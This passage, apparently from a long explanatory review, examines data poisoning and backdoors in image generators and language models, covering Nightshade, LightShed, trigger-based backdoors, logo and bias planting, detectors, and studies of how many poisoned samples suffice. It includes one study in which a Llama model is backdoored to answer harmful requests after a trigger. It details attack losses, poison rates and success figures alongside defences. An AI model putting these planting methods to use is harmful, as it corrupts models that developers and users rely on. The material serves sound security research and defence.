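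Ding and colleagues set out to explain this. They treat learning from captions as an attempt to line up two maps, one of texts and one of images, with the training pairs as fixed points. If "bird" leads to chandeliers, "lamp" leads to fish and "fish" leads to bicycles, the fixed points contradict each other and the honest pairs. The model can't satisfy all of them, so it settles on averages, and the average of a bird, a chandelier and several other things isn't a picture of anything. They measure the contradiction with a score called alignment difficulty:

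$$AD=\alpha\,AD_{\text{feature}}+(1-\alpha)\,AD_{\text{structure}}$$

The first term measures how far images are from their own captions. The second measures how poorly the distances between images match the distances between their captions. With α set to 0.8, the clean data scored 0.8 × 0.514 + 0.2 × 0.149, or 0.441. Poisoning one concept with 40 pairs in 50,000 can add no more than about 0.8 × 0.0008, or 0.0006, to this score, so the model can learn the false association as easily as a true one and keep its other associations intact.

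To test the theory, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 image-text pairs, with 40 poisoned pairs for each attacked concept, then prompted it for pictures of 1,000 common things. The table shows how often the picture matched the prompt.

| Attacked concepts | Poison rate (number of pairs) | Accuracy, mismatched pairs | Accuracy, altered photos with true captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
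| 100 | 8% (4,000) | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| 250 | 20% (10,000) | 43.3% | 62.0% |
| 500 | 40% (20,000) | 35.7% | 56.6% |

Poisoning 500 concepts with altered photos reduced accuracy about as much on untouched words as on poisoned ones, to 54.8% and 58.4% respectively. The damage to untouched words can't have come mainly from the poison spreading to related words, since 78% of the untouched words had no synonym in the list from which the researchers chose their targets. Attacking 500 less common words did about the same damage.

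Ding and colleagues describe 40 pairs per concept as very weak poisoning. That is true for any one concept, but the attacker supplied a fifth of all the training data when poisoning 250 concepts and two-fifths when poisoning 500. Older poisoning attacks also needed a fifth of the data. Concept sparsity, meaning that few training examples involve any one concept, was supposed to make such a large share unnecessary. An attacker could plausibly control that much of the data only in a small fine-tuning set.

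The theory is also limited. Ding and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that there is some set of poisoned data whose difficulty rises with the number of attacked concepts. They conjecture that a difficult dataset makes a model collapse, but they can't say at what difficulty score this happens. Their own results suggest that the score doesn't fully predict the damage. The data with 100 concepts poisoned by mismatched pairs scored 0.470, and the data with 500 concepts poisoned by altered photos scored 0.465, yet the second model did clearly worse (56.6% against 65.4%). The researchers computed the score with CLIP embeddings, and CLIP probably still embeds an altered photo of a dog as a dog, so the score would underrate that kind of poison.

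A developer would notice a collapsed model at once. Ding and colleagues report that traditional defences neither prevent the collapse nor reverse it efficiently, and that the practical remedy is to restore a version saved before the poisoned training. The developer still can't use the new dataset until someone finds the poisoned data in it.

### Filtering, new captions and LightShed

Shan and colleagues tested three defenses a developer could use before training: removing pairs on which an existing model has an unusually high loss, removing pairs whose image and caption don't match, and using software to write new captions for every image. They report that none of these stopped Nightshade. New captions fail because the software recognizes a dog in the altered image and writes a caption about a dog, which recreates the pair the attacker wanted. An attacker could also alter the image so that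 the captioning software writes the false caption itself.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) raised a stronger objection in *LightShed*. Because anyone can run Nightshade, they could use it and similar tools to make their own protected pictures, then train a model to recognise the traces. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed produces an estimate of the alteration to each picture, a copy of the picture with that estimate subtracted, and a confidence score for whether the picture was altered.

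In the researchers' test, LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and no clean ones. The LightShed website and a University of Cambridge announcement both call this "99.98% accuracy" and add that LightShed effectively removed the protection. But the percentage measures only detection, so it doesn't show how much of the poison's effect remains in the cleaned copies.

If the detection rate held on the open web, two of every 10,000 Nightshade pictures would go undetected, far too few to corrupt a concept. The rate might not hold, because people resize and recompress pictures before posting them, and Nightshade's makers can change how it alters a picture.

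Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade is still useful if developers can detect and discard its images, because it then works as a "do-not-train" label that, unlike a polite request, gives developers a reason to comply. An artist who wants only to stay out of the training data loses nothing when a filter catches the picture.

The answer fails if a developer can remove the alteration, because they can then train on the picture anyway. The claim about removal therefore matters most to artists, and the best-known number has no bearing on it.

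### Does removal work well enough?

The evidence on removal is better for Glaze, an older tool from the same team that protects an artist's style. Imitators usually fine-tune a generator on a few of the artist's pictures, and Glaze alters those pictures to spoil the imitation. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that imitators could get around this protection, for example by adding noise to a picture and then running it through an upscaling model. Glaze 2.0 came out after the main study, so the researchers repeated only some of their experiments, on one cartoonist's work with permission, and saw no improvement in protection. This is limited evidence about version 2.0, but the noise-and-upscale method was simple and used existing models.

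According to Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack. The page now offers version 2.2 and still links to Nightshade. Updates protect only pictures that artists post after installing them. A developer who has already saved a picture can wait for a better way to remove its protection, and the artist can't change the saved copy.

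Protective alterations have also become easier to remove. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that generally available models that redraw an existing picture can defeat them, so an imitator wouldn't need a purpose-built tool like LightShed. The researchers warned the makers of the affected schemes. They expect the problem to worsen as these models improve and call for urgent work on protections that can survive such an attack.

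Cleaning hundreds of millions of pictures with a generative model would be expensive for a developer and would slightly change the clean pictures too. A good detector cuts that cost because the developer has to clean only the pictures it flags. Detection and cleaning together are a greater threat to Nightshade than either alone.

### Poisoning as protest

Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a defence for content owners against scrapers that ignore opt-out requests. Artists took it up quickly, with 250,000 downloads in the first five days. According to the LightShed website, Glaze and Nightshade together have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, and interest in them was renewed in March 2025, when ChatGPT users began making pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. Copyright law protects particular works but not a style, so artists had little legal recourse.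 OpenAI then blocked some requests for the styles of living artists, but other companies may not do the same.

The number of Nightshade downloads is a poor measure of the threat to any model. One person may download several versions and post nothing, and nobody has published a count of Nightshade images online or in any training set. The experiments also coordinated the poison, which thousands of independent artists don't do. In Ding and colleagues' tests, each attacked word had one false meaning. If one artist's dog pictures look like cats to the model and another's look like handbags, their effects may partly cancel out.

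Nobody has publicly shown that Nightshade images damaged a deployed image generator. Such damage could have gone unreported, because a company that found poisoned images would have little reason to announce it and might just return to an earlier version of its model. But if the tool regularly broke commercial models, users would probably have noticed strange pictures for common words.

The researchers who broke the tools don't oppose their purpose. In TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), the team says the tools offer "only a false sense of protection", but team member Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi says the goal is to work with other scientists and help artists get tools that can withstand advanced attackers. An artist who believes that Nightshade keeps a picture out of training may post work they would otherwise have kept offline, so weak protection could leave them worse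 off than none.

People disagree about whether artists should poison data at all. Supporters can argue that the artist alters only their own work, captions it truthfully, and harms nobody who leaves it alone. However, the harm can reach people who never decided to take the work. A university researcher may train on a public list of links without knowing which artists objected. Because poison spreads to related words, a user may also get bad pictures of things the artist never drew. A company could also use the method to spoil a competitor's model, or a political group could use it to corrupt the images generated for a name.

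Nightshade can succeed as a protest without breaking a model, as long as developers expect checking and cleaning pictures taken without permission to cost more than licensing them. LightShed lowered the expected cost of checking and cleaning, and the 2026 work on ordinary image-to-image models lowered it further. No developer has said publicly what the checking costs or whether it has changed which pictures they license.

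## How are hidden triggers planted in image generators?

A backdoored image generator draws what users ask for unless a trigger appears in the prompt. Then it may add a logo, change the style, draw a cat instead of a dog, or produce an image unrelated to the request. Unlike Nightshade's damage, a backdoor can go unnoticed when a developer tests the generator with common words.

The trigger is usually text, because users give these models only text. Since the victim normally writes the prompt, an attacker might offer a prompt-writing tool that inserts the trigger, or choose trigger words that many people already type. The attacker might also type the trigger themselves to produce a damaging picture.

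### Altering the text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 by changing only its text encoder, which comes from CLIP. Their attacker downloads the encoder, plants a backdoor and shares the altered copy, perhaps at a web address that resembles the official one. The attack requires a collection of English sentences but no images. It minimises this loss:

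$$L=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'}d\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X}d\big(E(y),\tilde E(v\oplus b)\big)$$

E is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and Ẽ is the copy that the attacker changes. The first term compares their embeddings of ordinary prompts w. In the second, v ⊕ b is a prompt containing the trigger b, and y is the text whose embedding the attacker wants that prompt to receive. The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, so −1 is a perfect match. With β = 0.1, an encoder that matches E on ordinary prompts but gives triggered prompts a similarity of only 0.3 to y has a loss of −1.03. Reaching the lowest possible loss, −1.1, requires changing the embeddings of triggered prompts to match that of y. The rest of the generator then receives nearly the same embedding as if the user had typed y.

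In the main experiments, the trigger was a letter from another alphabet that looks identical to a Latin one. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics card, and using more than 3,200 triggered prompts didn't improve the results further. Struppek and colleagues measured how well the pictures matched the attacker's text, but didn't report an attack success rate. They found that an encoder with 32 backdoors still reliably produced the intended content, and its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly from the clean encoder's 69.8%. In some pictures, parts of the user's own request still appeared despite the swapped letter.

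A user who suspects this attack can easily remove the backdoor by reinstalling the text encoder from a trusted source, because the attack changes no other part of the generator.

### Changing the training loss

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) planted three kinds of behaviour in Stable Diffusion 1.4: a fixed small picture in the corner of the image, one object in place of another, and a style such as watercolour. They changed the network that removes noise and left the text encoder as it was. Although the title mentions only data poisoning, their attacker also controls the training run.

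To turn dogs into cats, they took captioned cat pictures, changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions and added the trigger. They then trained the network with this loss:

$$L=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{cat}},t,c_{\text{trigger, dog}})-\hat\epsilon(z_{\text{cat}},t,c_{\text{cat}})\rVert_2^2+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{dog}},t,c_{\text{dog}})-\hat\epsilon(z_{\text{dog}},t,c_{\text{dog}})\rVert_2^2$$

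Here z is a noisy picture, t the noise level and c the embedded caption. ε_θ is the network the attacker trains, and ε̂ is a frozen copy of the original. The first term trains the network to respond to "trigger, dog" as the original responds to "cat". The second term keeps its response to ordinary dog captions unchanged.

This took 250 pairs for each animal and 8,000 training steps. The object swaps succeeded 65.8% and 73.0% of the time, and the style changes 60.1% to 75.7%. The corner picture was easier to plant, with success rates of 88.5% to 98.8% after 2,000 steps. Picture quality for ordinary prompts hardly changed, with FID (lower is better) going from 12.97 to between 12.75 and 13.44. The object backdoor also affected words with related meanings. A triggered request for a puppy produced a kitten, although the word "puppy" had never appeared in the backdoor training.

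Zhai and colleagues also tried to plant the corner picture through ordinary training on poisoned pairs, without the special loss. The backdoor still worked, but the model reproduced the picture less exactly and its ordinary images were worse. An attacker who controls only the training data could therefore probably plant a crude version.

The corner-picture backdoor largely survived 10,000 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean pictures whose captions began with the trigger removed the backdoor quickly, while putting the trigger at random positions in the captions worked more slowly. To use this remedy, a defender has to know the trigger and preferably its position in the caption.

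### A handful of pictures

Personalisation methods teach a generator a new subject, such as the user's own dog, from a few photos and an invented name. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can use these methods to plant a backdoor by pairing the name with photos of something else. For example, if the photos given for the dog's name all show a particular backpack, prompts containing the name will produce that backpack. In this attack, the attacker runs the personalisation and publishes the resulting model.

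Textual Inversion and DreamBooth can each plant a hidden trigger using four to six photos. Textual Inversion adds one entry to the text encoder's dictionary and leaves the image network unchanged. In tests, the backdoor succeeded at least 99% of the time, and ordinary pictures were about as good as before. The trigger can be an ordinary-looking phrase, such as an adjective and a noun, which the altered dictionary stores as a single new entry. DreamBooth retrains the image network instead. Its success rates ranged from 44% to 100%, and it badly damaged the model. When asked for a backpack without the trigger, the poisoned models drew something that CLIP classified as a backpack only 9% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the clean model.

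The attack needs only a few photos, but most of them have to be wrong. With Textual Inversion and six photos, two wrong ones gave success rates of 1% to 2%, three gave 49% and 75%, and five gave 98% and 99%. People who personalise a model with their own photos would notice that most of them show the wrong thing, so the danger is mainly to people who download a model that a stranger has personalised. Huang and colleagues consider the planted entry hard to find among the tens of thousands of others in the model's dictionary, although anyone who has the original dictionary could compare the two.

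### Pieces of a copyrighted picture

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a data-only attack in which the attacker owns the copyright to a picture and wants a company's generator to reproduce it, as evidence for a lawsuit. The company has excluded the picture from its training data, so the attacker supplies it in pieces.

Software first splits the picture to be reproduced into about five elements and describes each in a short phrase. An image generator then creates a new scene around each element, and a language model writes a caption that contains the element's phrase. Each image-caption pair looks like an ordinary picture with an accurate caption, and a copy detector discards any scene that resembles the original too closely. The trigger is a prompt that combines all the phrases. A model that has learned what each phrase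 looks like can put the elements back together.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an average of 118 poisoned images per target and counted a generated picture as a copy if the detector's similarity score exceeded 0.5. With 10,000 clean images (a poison rate of 1.19%), 15.7% of the pictures from the trigger prompt were copies. With 60,000 clean images (0.20%), 1.1% were. The paper's abstract gives the 0.20% poison rate but not the low success rate at that level. Even a low success rate can be enough, though, because a plaintiff needs only one good copy and can generate many pictures. The models' ordinary pictures scored about the same as those from models fine-tuned on clean data.

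The 0.5 threshold suits some tests better than others. In one test, on Pokémon pictures, the average picture already scored 0.486 with its nearest neighbour, so some "copies" may just be similar-looking Pokémon. The figures above are less exposed to this problem because they are for pictures from the generator Midjourney, tested against unrelated clean data.

The proposed method of poisoning the training set is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues suggest buying expired web addresses and changing the captions, but buying an address doesn't let an attacker edit the captions in a published list, so the attacker would need another way to get altered captions into the training set.

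### Logos without a trigger

The *Silent Branding Attack* changes what the model draws for almost any prompt. It has no trigger, so strictly it isn't a backdoor. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) noticed that a generator fine-tuned on pictures that all contained the same toy drew the toy everywhere, even though no caption mentioned it. If the captions never mention a repeated object, the model has no word to attach it to and learns it as part of how pictures look.

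One attack uses poisoned training data to spread logos. Its software trains a generator on the logo, has it lightly redraw each training picture to find where the logo would naturally appear, and then paints the logo there in the picture's own style. The attacker leaves the captions unchanged and uploads the altered dataset for others to use.

The table shows how often SDXL's images included the logo when the prompt didn't mention it, averaged over eight invented logos. One dataset contained general pictures made with Midjourney, and the other contained tarot cards for teaching the model a style.

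| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney pictures | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

An attacker can reach poison rates this high only by supplying the dataset. Tying the logo to one kind of object made the attack much more effective. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on backpacks, poisoning 5% of the data made it appear in 48.5% of the generated backpack pictures.

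Image quality and the match between prompt and picture barely changed. Human reviewers who saw 25 altered pictures mixed with 25 originals rarely spotted the alterations, and GPT-4o, checking pictures one by one, rejected altered ones about as often as it wrongly rejected originals. GPT-4o detected the repeated logo when given several pictures at once, but this is expensive for a large dataset. The logos can also spread to other models, since a second model fine-tuned on the poisoned model's pictures drew them too.

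### Planting a bias

A planted bias changes only details the prompt leaves open, so each picture still shows what the user asked for. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Naseh, Roh and colleagues used two ordinary words together as the trigger. For example, a prompt containing "president" and "writing" produces a bald president with a red tie.

The attacker asks a commercial image generator for pictures that show the bias, such as baldness and a tie, and leaves those details out of the captions. The captions are still accurate, so the pairs pass a standard CLIP filter. The attacker also adds clean pairs that contain only one of the two trigger words, so that the model learns to show the bias only when both appear. Naseh and colleagues used 400 poisoned pairs, at a total cost of $13 to $18, and tested each bias on 6,000 pictures from 300 varied prompts.

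| Trigger words and planted feature | Model | Both words, clean model | Both words, poisoned | One word, clean model | One word, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, writing: bald with a red tie | SDXL | 12.0% | 64.6% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| Chinese, eating: elderly person | SDXL | 43.9% | 68.8% | 27.6% | 36.2% |
| Professor, cinematic: woman | SDXL | 8.6% | 68.5% | 15.3% | 48.8% |
| President, writing: yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 13.5% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 21.7% |
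| Doctor, reading: dark-skinned doctor | Stable Diffusion 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 13.2% | 32.6% |
| Einstein, writing: top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.6% | 9.9% |

Naseh and colleagues say the biases became four to eight times as common. That fits every row except the elderly one, where the clean model already drew the feature 44% of the time. One of the two trigger words can also raise the rate by itself, most clearly for the professor, where it rose from 15% to 49%. The scores for how well pictures matched their prompts barely changed.

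A single picture of a woman professor doesn't reveal the bias, so a user would have to count many pictures to notice it. The bias was measured with a vision-language model, whose labels matched people's on 98% of pictures in one category and 90% in another. Further fine-tuning on clean data weakened the bias, but it remained stronger than in the clean model.

### Signs in the attention maps

The cross-attention weights for each word in a prompt form a map over the picture, and words like "dog" and "bus" normally have different maps. *T2IShield* (2024) reports that a backdoor trigger makes the maps resemble one another, which it calls the Assimilation Phenomenon. It uses this similarity to detect, locate and disable triggers.

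*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two tests from an earlier method, which compare the attention maps of the words in a prompt. One uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, to measure how consistent the maps are. In a two-cell picture, for example, if "dog" has the map (1, 0) and "bus" has (0, 1), each lies 0.71 from their average. If a trigger turns both maps into (0.5, 0.5), the distance is zero and the prompt looks suspicious. The other test uses the maps' covariance, which captures how they vary together. The 2025 paper's own method instead tracks how attention changes over the steps of generating a picture, and is meant to work whichever part of the generator the attacker altered.

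These tests should work best when the trigger replaces the whole picture, as in Struppek and colleagues' fixed-description attack. Zhai and colleagues found that the trigger for turning dogs into cats drew attention mainly to the nose, whiskers and ears. A backdoor that changes only such details probably leaves the other words' maps mostly normal.

Another detector, UFID, varies the prompt slightly and checks whether the pictures stay suspiciously alike. A planted bias would probably get past it, since the pictures can differ in everything except the tie. A simpler defence alters characters or words in every prompt to break the trigger. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) reports that this works well against triggers but greatly degrades ordinary pictures. The paper also reports that T2IShield's tests identify backdoored prompts effectively, and it presents a new attack designed to be stealthier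 with a high success rate.

Most existing methods for removing a concept, such as a planted bias, from an image generator require the defender to know what to remove. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) combines detection with removal, and shows pictures from Stable Diffusion 2 in which most of the planted features have disappeared.

### Newer generators

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion versions from 2022 and 2023. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, both from 2024, replace the older noise-removing network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and use several text encoders. If an attacker alters only one encoder, the others may counteract the change. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) tests backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3's three encoders and describes backdoor attacks on both generators as largely unexplored.

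The logo attack gives some direct evidence that poisoned pictures can affect different models, because it depends on the training pictures and not on a particular model. When every training picture was altered, FLUX drew the logo in 23.9% of pictures after training on the Midjourney set and 33.9% after training on the tarot cards. Both figures are lower than SDXL's, but Jang and colleagues warn against comparing them directly because the models differ in architecture and resolution.

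Wang and colleagues claim in their title that stronger models are easier to backdoor. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 with 10% of the training data poisoned. The rate of copied pictures rose from 18.1% in version 1.1 to 47.6% in version 1.4, then dipped to 45.5% in version 1.5. Because these versions are stages in the training of a single model, the trend may reflect how much training each one had received, and it is weak evidence about generators with a different design.

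## Does more clean data dilute the poison?

Suppose an attacker has planted 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset, and the developer then makes the dataset ten times larger by adding clean pairs. If the attack's success depends on the share of pairs that are poisoned, the attacker now needs 3,000 to do the same damage, so size partly protects web-scale datasets. If it depends on the number of poisoned pairs, 300 are still enough, and the larger dataset only gives the attacker more places to put them.

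### Why both hypotheses are plausible

Training minimises the average loss over all examples, so each poisoned example counts for less as the dataset grows. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, derive how far a small poison rate ε moves a trained model:

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$$

Here θ_0 and θ_ε are the parameters of the clean and poisoned models. The vector g is the gradient of the poison's loss minus the gradient of the clean loss, and H is the curvature of the clean loss, or how sharply it rises as the parameters move away from θ_0. Halving the poison rate halves the shift from θ_0 to θ_ε. Halder and colleagues wanted to explain how poison lowers a language model's general quality, not how backdoors form. *TraceGuard* (2026), a method for filtering poisoned image-text data, also states its condition for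 a successful attack in terms of the poison rate.

The formula requires the clean loss to rise in every direction, and a backdoor may violate that condition. If no clean example contains the trigger, the model's response to the trigger can change without raising the clean loss. Training on clean examples then does little to remove that response.

A simplified calculation shows how the same training process can support either hypothesis. Let w be the strength of the model's response to the trigger. At each step, poisoned pairs in the batch strengthen it, while other effects, such as the slight shrinking of all parameters that many developers apply, weaken it:

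$$w_{s+1}=(1-\lambda)\,w_s+\eta\,p_s$$

p_s is the poisoned share of batch s, η is the strength of the push, and λ is the fraction of the response that fades at each step. With 300 poisoned pairs, 30 epochs and batches of 1,000, the model sees poisoned pairs 9,000 times, so the values of p_s add up to 9. If nothing fades, w ends at 9η for any size of dataset, as the number hypothesis predicts. If λ is 0.0001, w settles at about η times the poison rate divided by λ. That is η for 3 million pairs but 0.0003η/0.1, or 0.003η, for a billion, as the share hypothesis predicts.

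The answer therefore depends partly on how much the response fades between poisoned pairs. The calculation also assumes 30 epochs for both datasets. If a developer trains for fewer epochs on the larger dataset, the model sees each poisoned pair less often, which weakens the attack under either hypothesis.

### The 2021 test on CLIP

Carlini and Terzis kept the number of patched images fixed and varied how much of Conceptual Captions they trained on. With 300 patched images, the backdoor z-score stayed almost constant from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 images, the score stayed steady up to a million pairs but dropped at two and three million. They suggest that once an attacker has inserted enough samples to pass a threshold, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

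A threshold in the poison rate would explain the results equally well. With 75 poisoned images, the attack still worked on one million pairs (a rate of 0.0075%) but was weaker on two million (0.00375%). If a backdoor needs a rate somewhere between those two, 300 images would have been enough in every dataset tested, since the largest had 3 million pairs. The attack with 300 images would start to fail somewhere between 4 and 8 million pairs.

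The z-score also might not show a gradual weakening of the backdoor. Two images can't have a similarity above 1, so in this model the score can't rise much above 6, and a very strong backdoor would score about the same as a moderately strong one.

At the same poison rate, the targeted attack on a single photo succeeded half as often in a dataset five times the size. This doesn't fit either hypothesis neatly. If success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, the attack should have worked better in the larger dataset, which had more of them. If it depends on their share, the attack should have worked equally well in both. But the gap may be partly noise, and the datasets differed in more than size.

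Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the model. They never managed to backdoor a model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million, the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Developers usually train larger models on larger datasets, so a larger model's ability to learn rare patterns could offset some of the dilution. The experiments varied model size and dataset size separately, though, and even the largest model was small by current standards.

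### 250 documents in language models

The largest test of this question used text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount, and ran every setting three times, for 72 models in total.

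The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers counted the attack as a success if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poison rate fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack. Model size and data grew together in most of these runs, but the runs with half and double the data separate the two over a fourfold range of data.

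Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned finished models. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch to German over 80% of the time after the trigger, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted this equation to the results, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

$$ASR=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

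For 80% success, the equation gives 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000. The experiments needed 50 to 90, so the equation is a better guide to how slowly the requirement grows than to how many examples are needed.

Poisoned examples were less effective when packed into a few dense batches than when the same number was spread over more batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Clean training after the poison also weakened the backdoor, which suggests that the backdoor fades, but slowly enough that 250 poisoned documents were still effective in runs of this length.

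### Why the result may not carry over to images

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex backdoors may need more data. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The German backdoor and a fine-tuned one that made Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests extend the evidence beyond gibberish, but in all of these cases a text trigger changes text output.

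The training signal also differs. A language model makes hundreds of wrong predictions in each gibberish document, and training corrects every one. A CLIP-style model has one image and one caption to match, and training can reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding instead of the image's. The size of the correction also depends on which other pairs are in the batch. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many patched photos an attacker would need.

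Even the independence from dataset size may hold only when the added clean data is unrelated to the backdoor. In the Llama experiment, the researchers always matched the poisoned examples with an equal number of refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and the extra clean data was harmless instructions. In the pretraining experiment, the clean text presumably didn't contain the trigger. Both experiments show that a model can learn a backdoor despite large amounts of unrelated data, but neither tested what happens when the clean data contradicts the poison more often.

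### What newer tests on images add

Yao and colleagues varied dataset size in their 2025 experiments on CLIP and kept the poison rate fixed. Attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs, then levelled off, which they read as support for the number hypothesis. This result counts against a pure share hypothesis, which predicts no change. But the number of poisoned pairs grew with the clean data, so the test can't show whether clean data dilutes a fixed number of them. The models trained on more data also had more training steps, which could have helped the attack.

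Their attack also needed more poisoned pairs on the noisier YFCC dataset than on Conceptual Captions, so no single number applies to every dataset. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) reports an even larger gap between tasks. Its attack needed about ten poisoned examples to reach nearly 100% success on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, but about 1,500 on FashionIQ, a clothing-search dataset.

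Tran and Nguyen found that tripling the poisoned examples used against assistants from 1,000 to 3,000 raised the attack's success rate on visual questions only from 73.07% to 73.27%. The attack had evidently reached its limit, and they didn't test adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison.

*Trigger without Trace* compared poison rates of 10% to 70% in image generators, far above what an attacker could reach on the web. The copyright attack by Wang and colleagues provides better evidence. Its success rate fell from 15.7% to 1.1% when they mixed the same number of poisoned images with six times as many clean ones. This looks like dilution, but training for a fixed number of steps would have the same effect, because the model would then see each poisoned image about a sixth as often.

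### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026, *Homeopathic Learning*) trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified patched versions of those four digits as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

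Without the added images, the network could learn the wrong labels from the digits alone, since every 0 to 4 in its training data was labelled 7. With the clean images added, the digits alone no longer predicted the label, so the network had to use the patch. Ordinary captioned photos provide the same contrast for a patch backdoor in CLIP.

Clarke and colleagues also found that, in language models, clean examples strengthened the backdoor most when they closely resembled the poisoned ones. Unrelated instruction data weakened the backdoor, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues didn't test image-text models.

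### Competing only with the same concept

A position between the two hypotheses is that poison competes only with clean data about the same concept. Shan and colleagues' concept sparsity argument for image generators is one version of it. Halder and colleagues' solvable model has a similar structure, since it learns a separate weight for each feature and each example affects only one. Leaving out regularisation and the trimming of extreme values, the error in a feature's weight is

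$$\text{error}=b\,\frac{N_p}{N_p+A_c}$$

N_p is the number of poisoned examples involving the feature, A_c is the total weight of the clean examples involving it, and b is the error that poison alone would cause. If N_p and A_c are both 50, the error is half of b. Adding a million examples about other features doesn't change the error, but adding 50 clean examples about the same feature reduces it to a third of b.

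Several experiments fit this account. Yang and colleagues' attack failed when the target was "person", a concept common in the clean photos. Miao and colleagues' protection weakened when some of a person's photos stayed unaltered. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports that images a classifier already recognises confidently are harder to poison. Its measure of that confidence was less reliable on a dataset with only 500 images per class, which the paper attributes to undertrained models.

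### Three predictions for a billion pairs

Suppose an attacker needs 300 patched images in a dataset of 3 million pairs to create a backdoor, which is roughly the number Carlini and Terzis used. Suppose also that changing the meaning of "dog" without a trigger takes one poisoned pair for every clean dog pair. This ratio is an assumption. If 0.1% of captions mention dogs, as Shan and colleagues found in LAION-Aesthetic, changing the meaning would take 3,000 poisoned pairs in the small dataset and a million in one with a billion pairs.

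| What determines success | Patch backdoor, 3 million pairs | Patch backdoor, 1 billion pairs | Changing "dog", 3 million pairs | Changing "dog", 1 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole dataset | 300 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Number of poisoned pairs | 300 | 300 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Competition within the concept | 300 | 300 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |

The same-concept account matches the number hypothesis for backdoors, because no clean pairs contain the patch. For dogs it matches the share hypothesis, because the number of clean dog pairs grows with the dataset. Attacking a rare concept takes fewer poisoned pairs, but that number also rises as the dataset grows. A word that appears in one of every 100,000 captions has 30 clean pairs in the small dataset and 10,000 in the large one.

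Needing 100,000 patched images wouldn't by itself rule out an attack. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that expired domains hosted 0.37% of the 1.27 billion images in a LAION list, or about 4.7 million, though not all of those domains were for sale. But the captions for those images are fixed, and few of them would be about bananas.

### An experiment that could decide it

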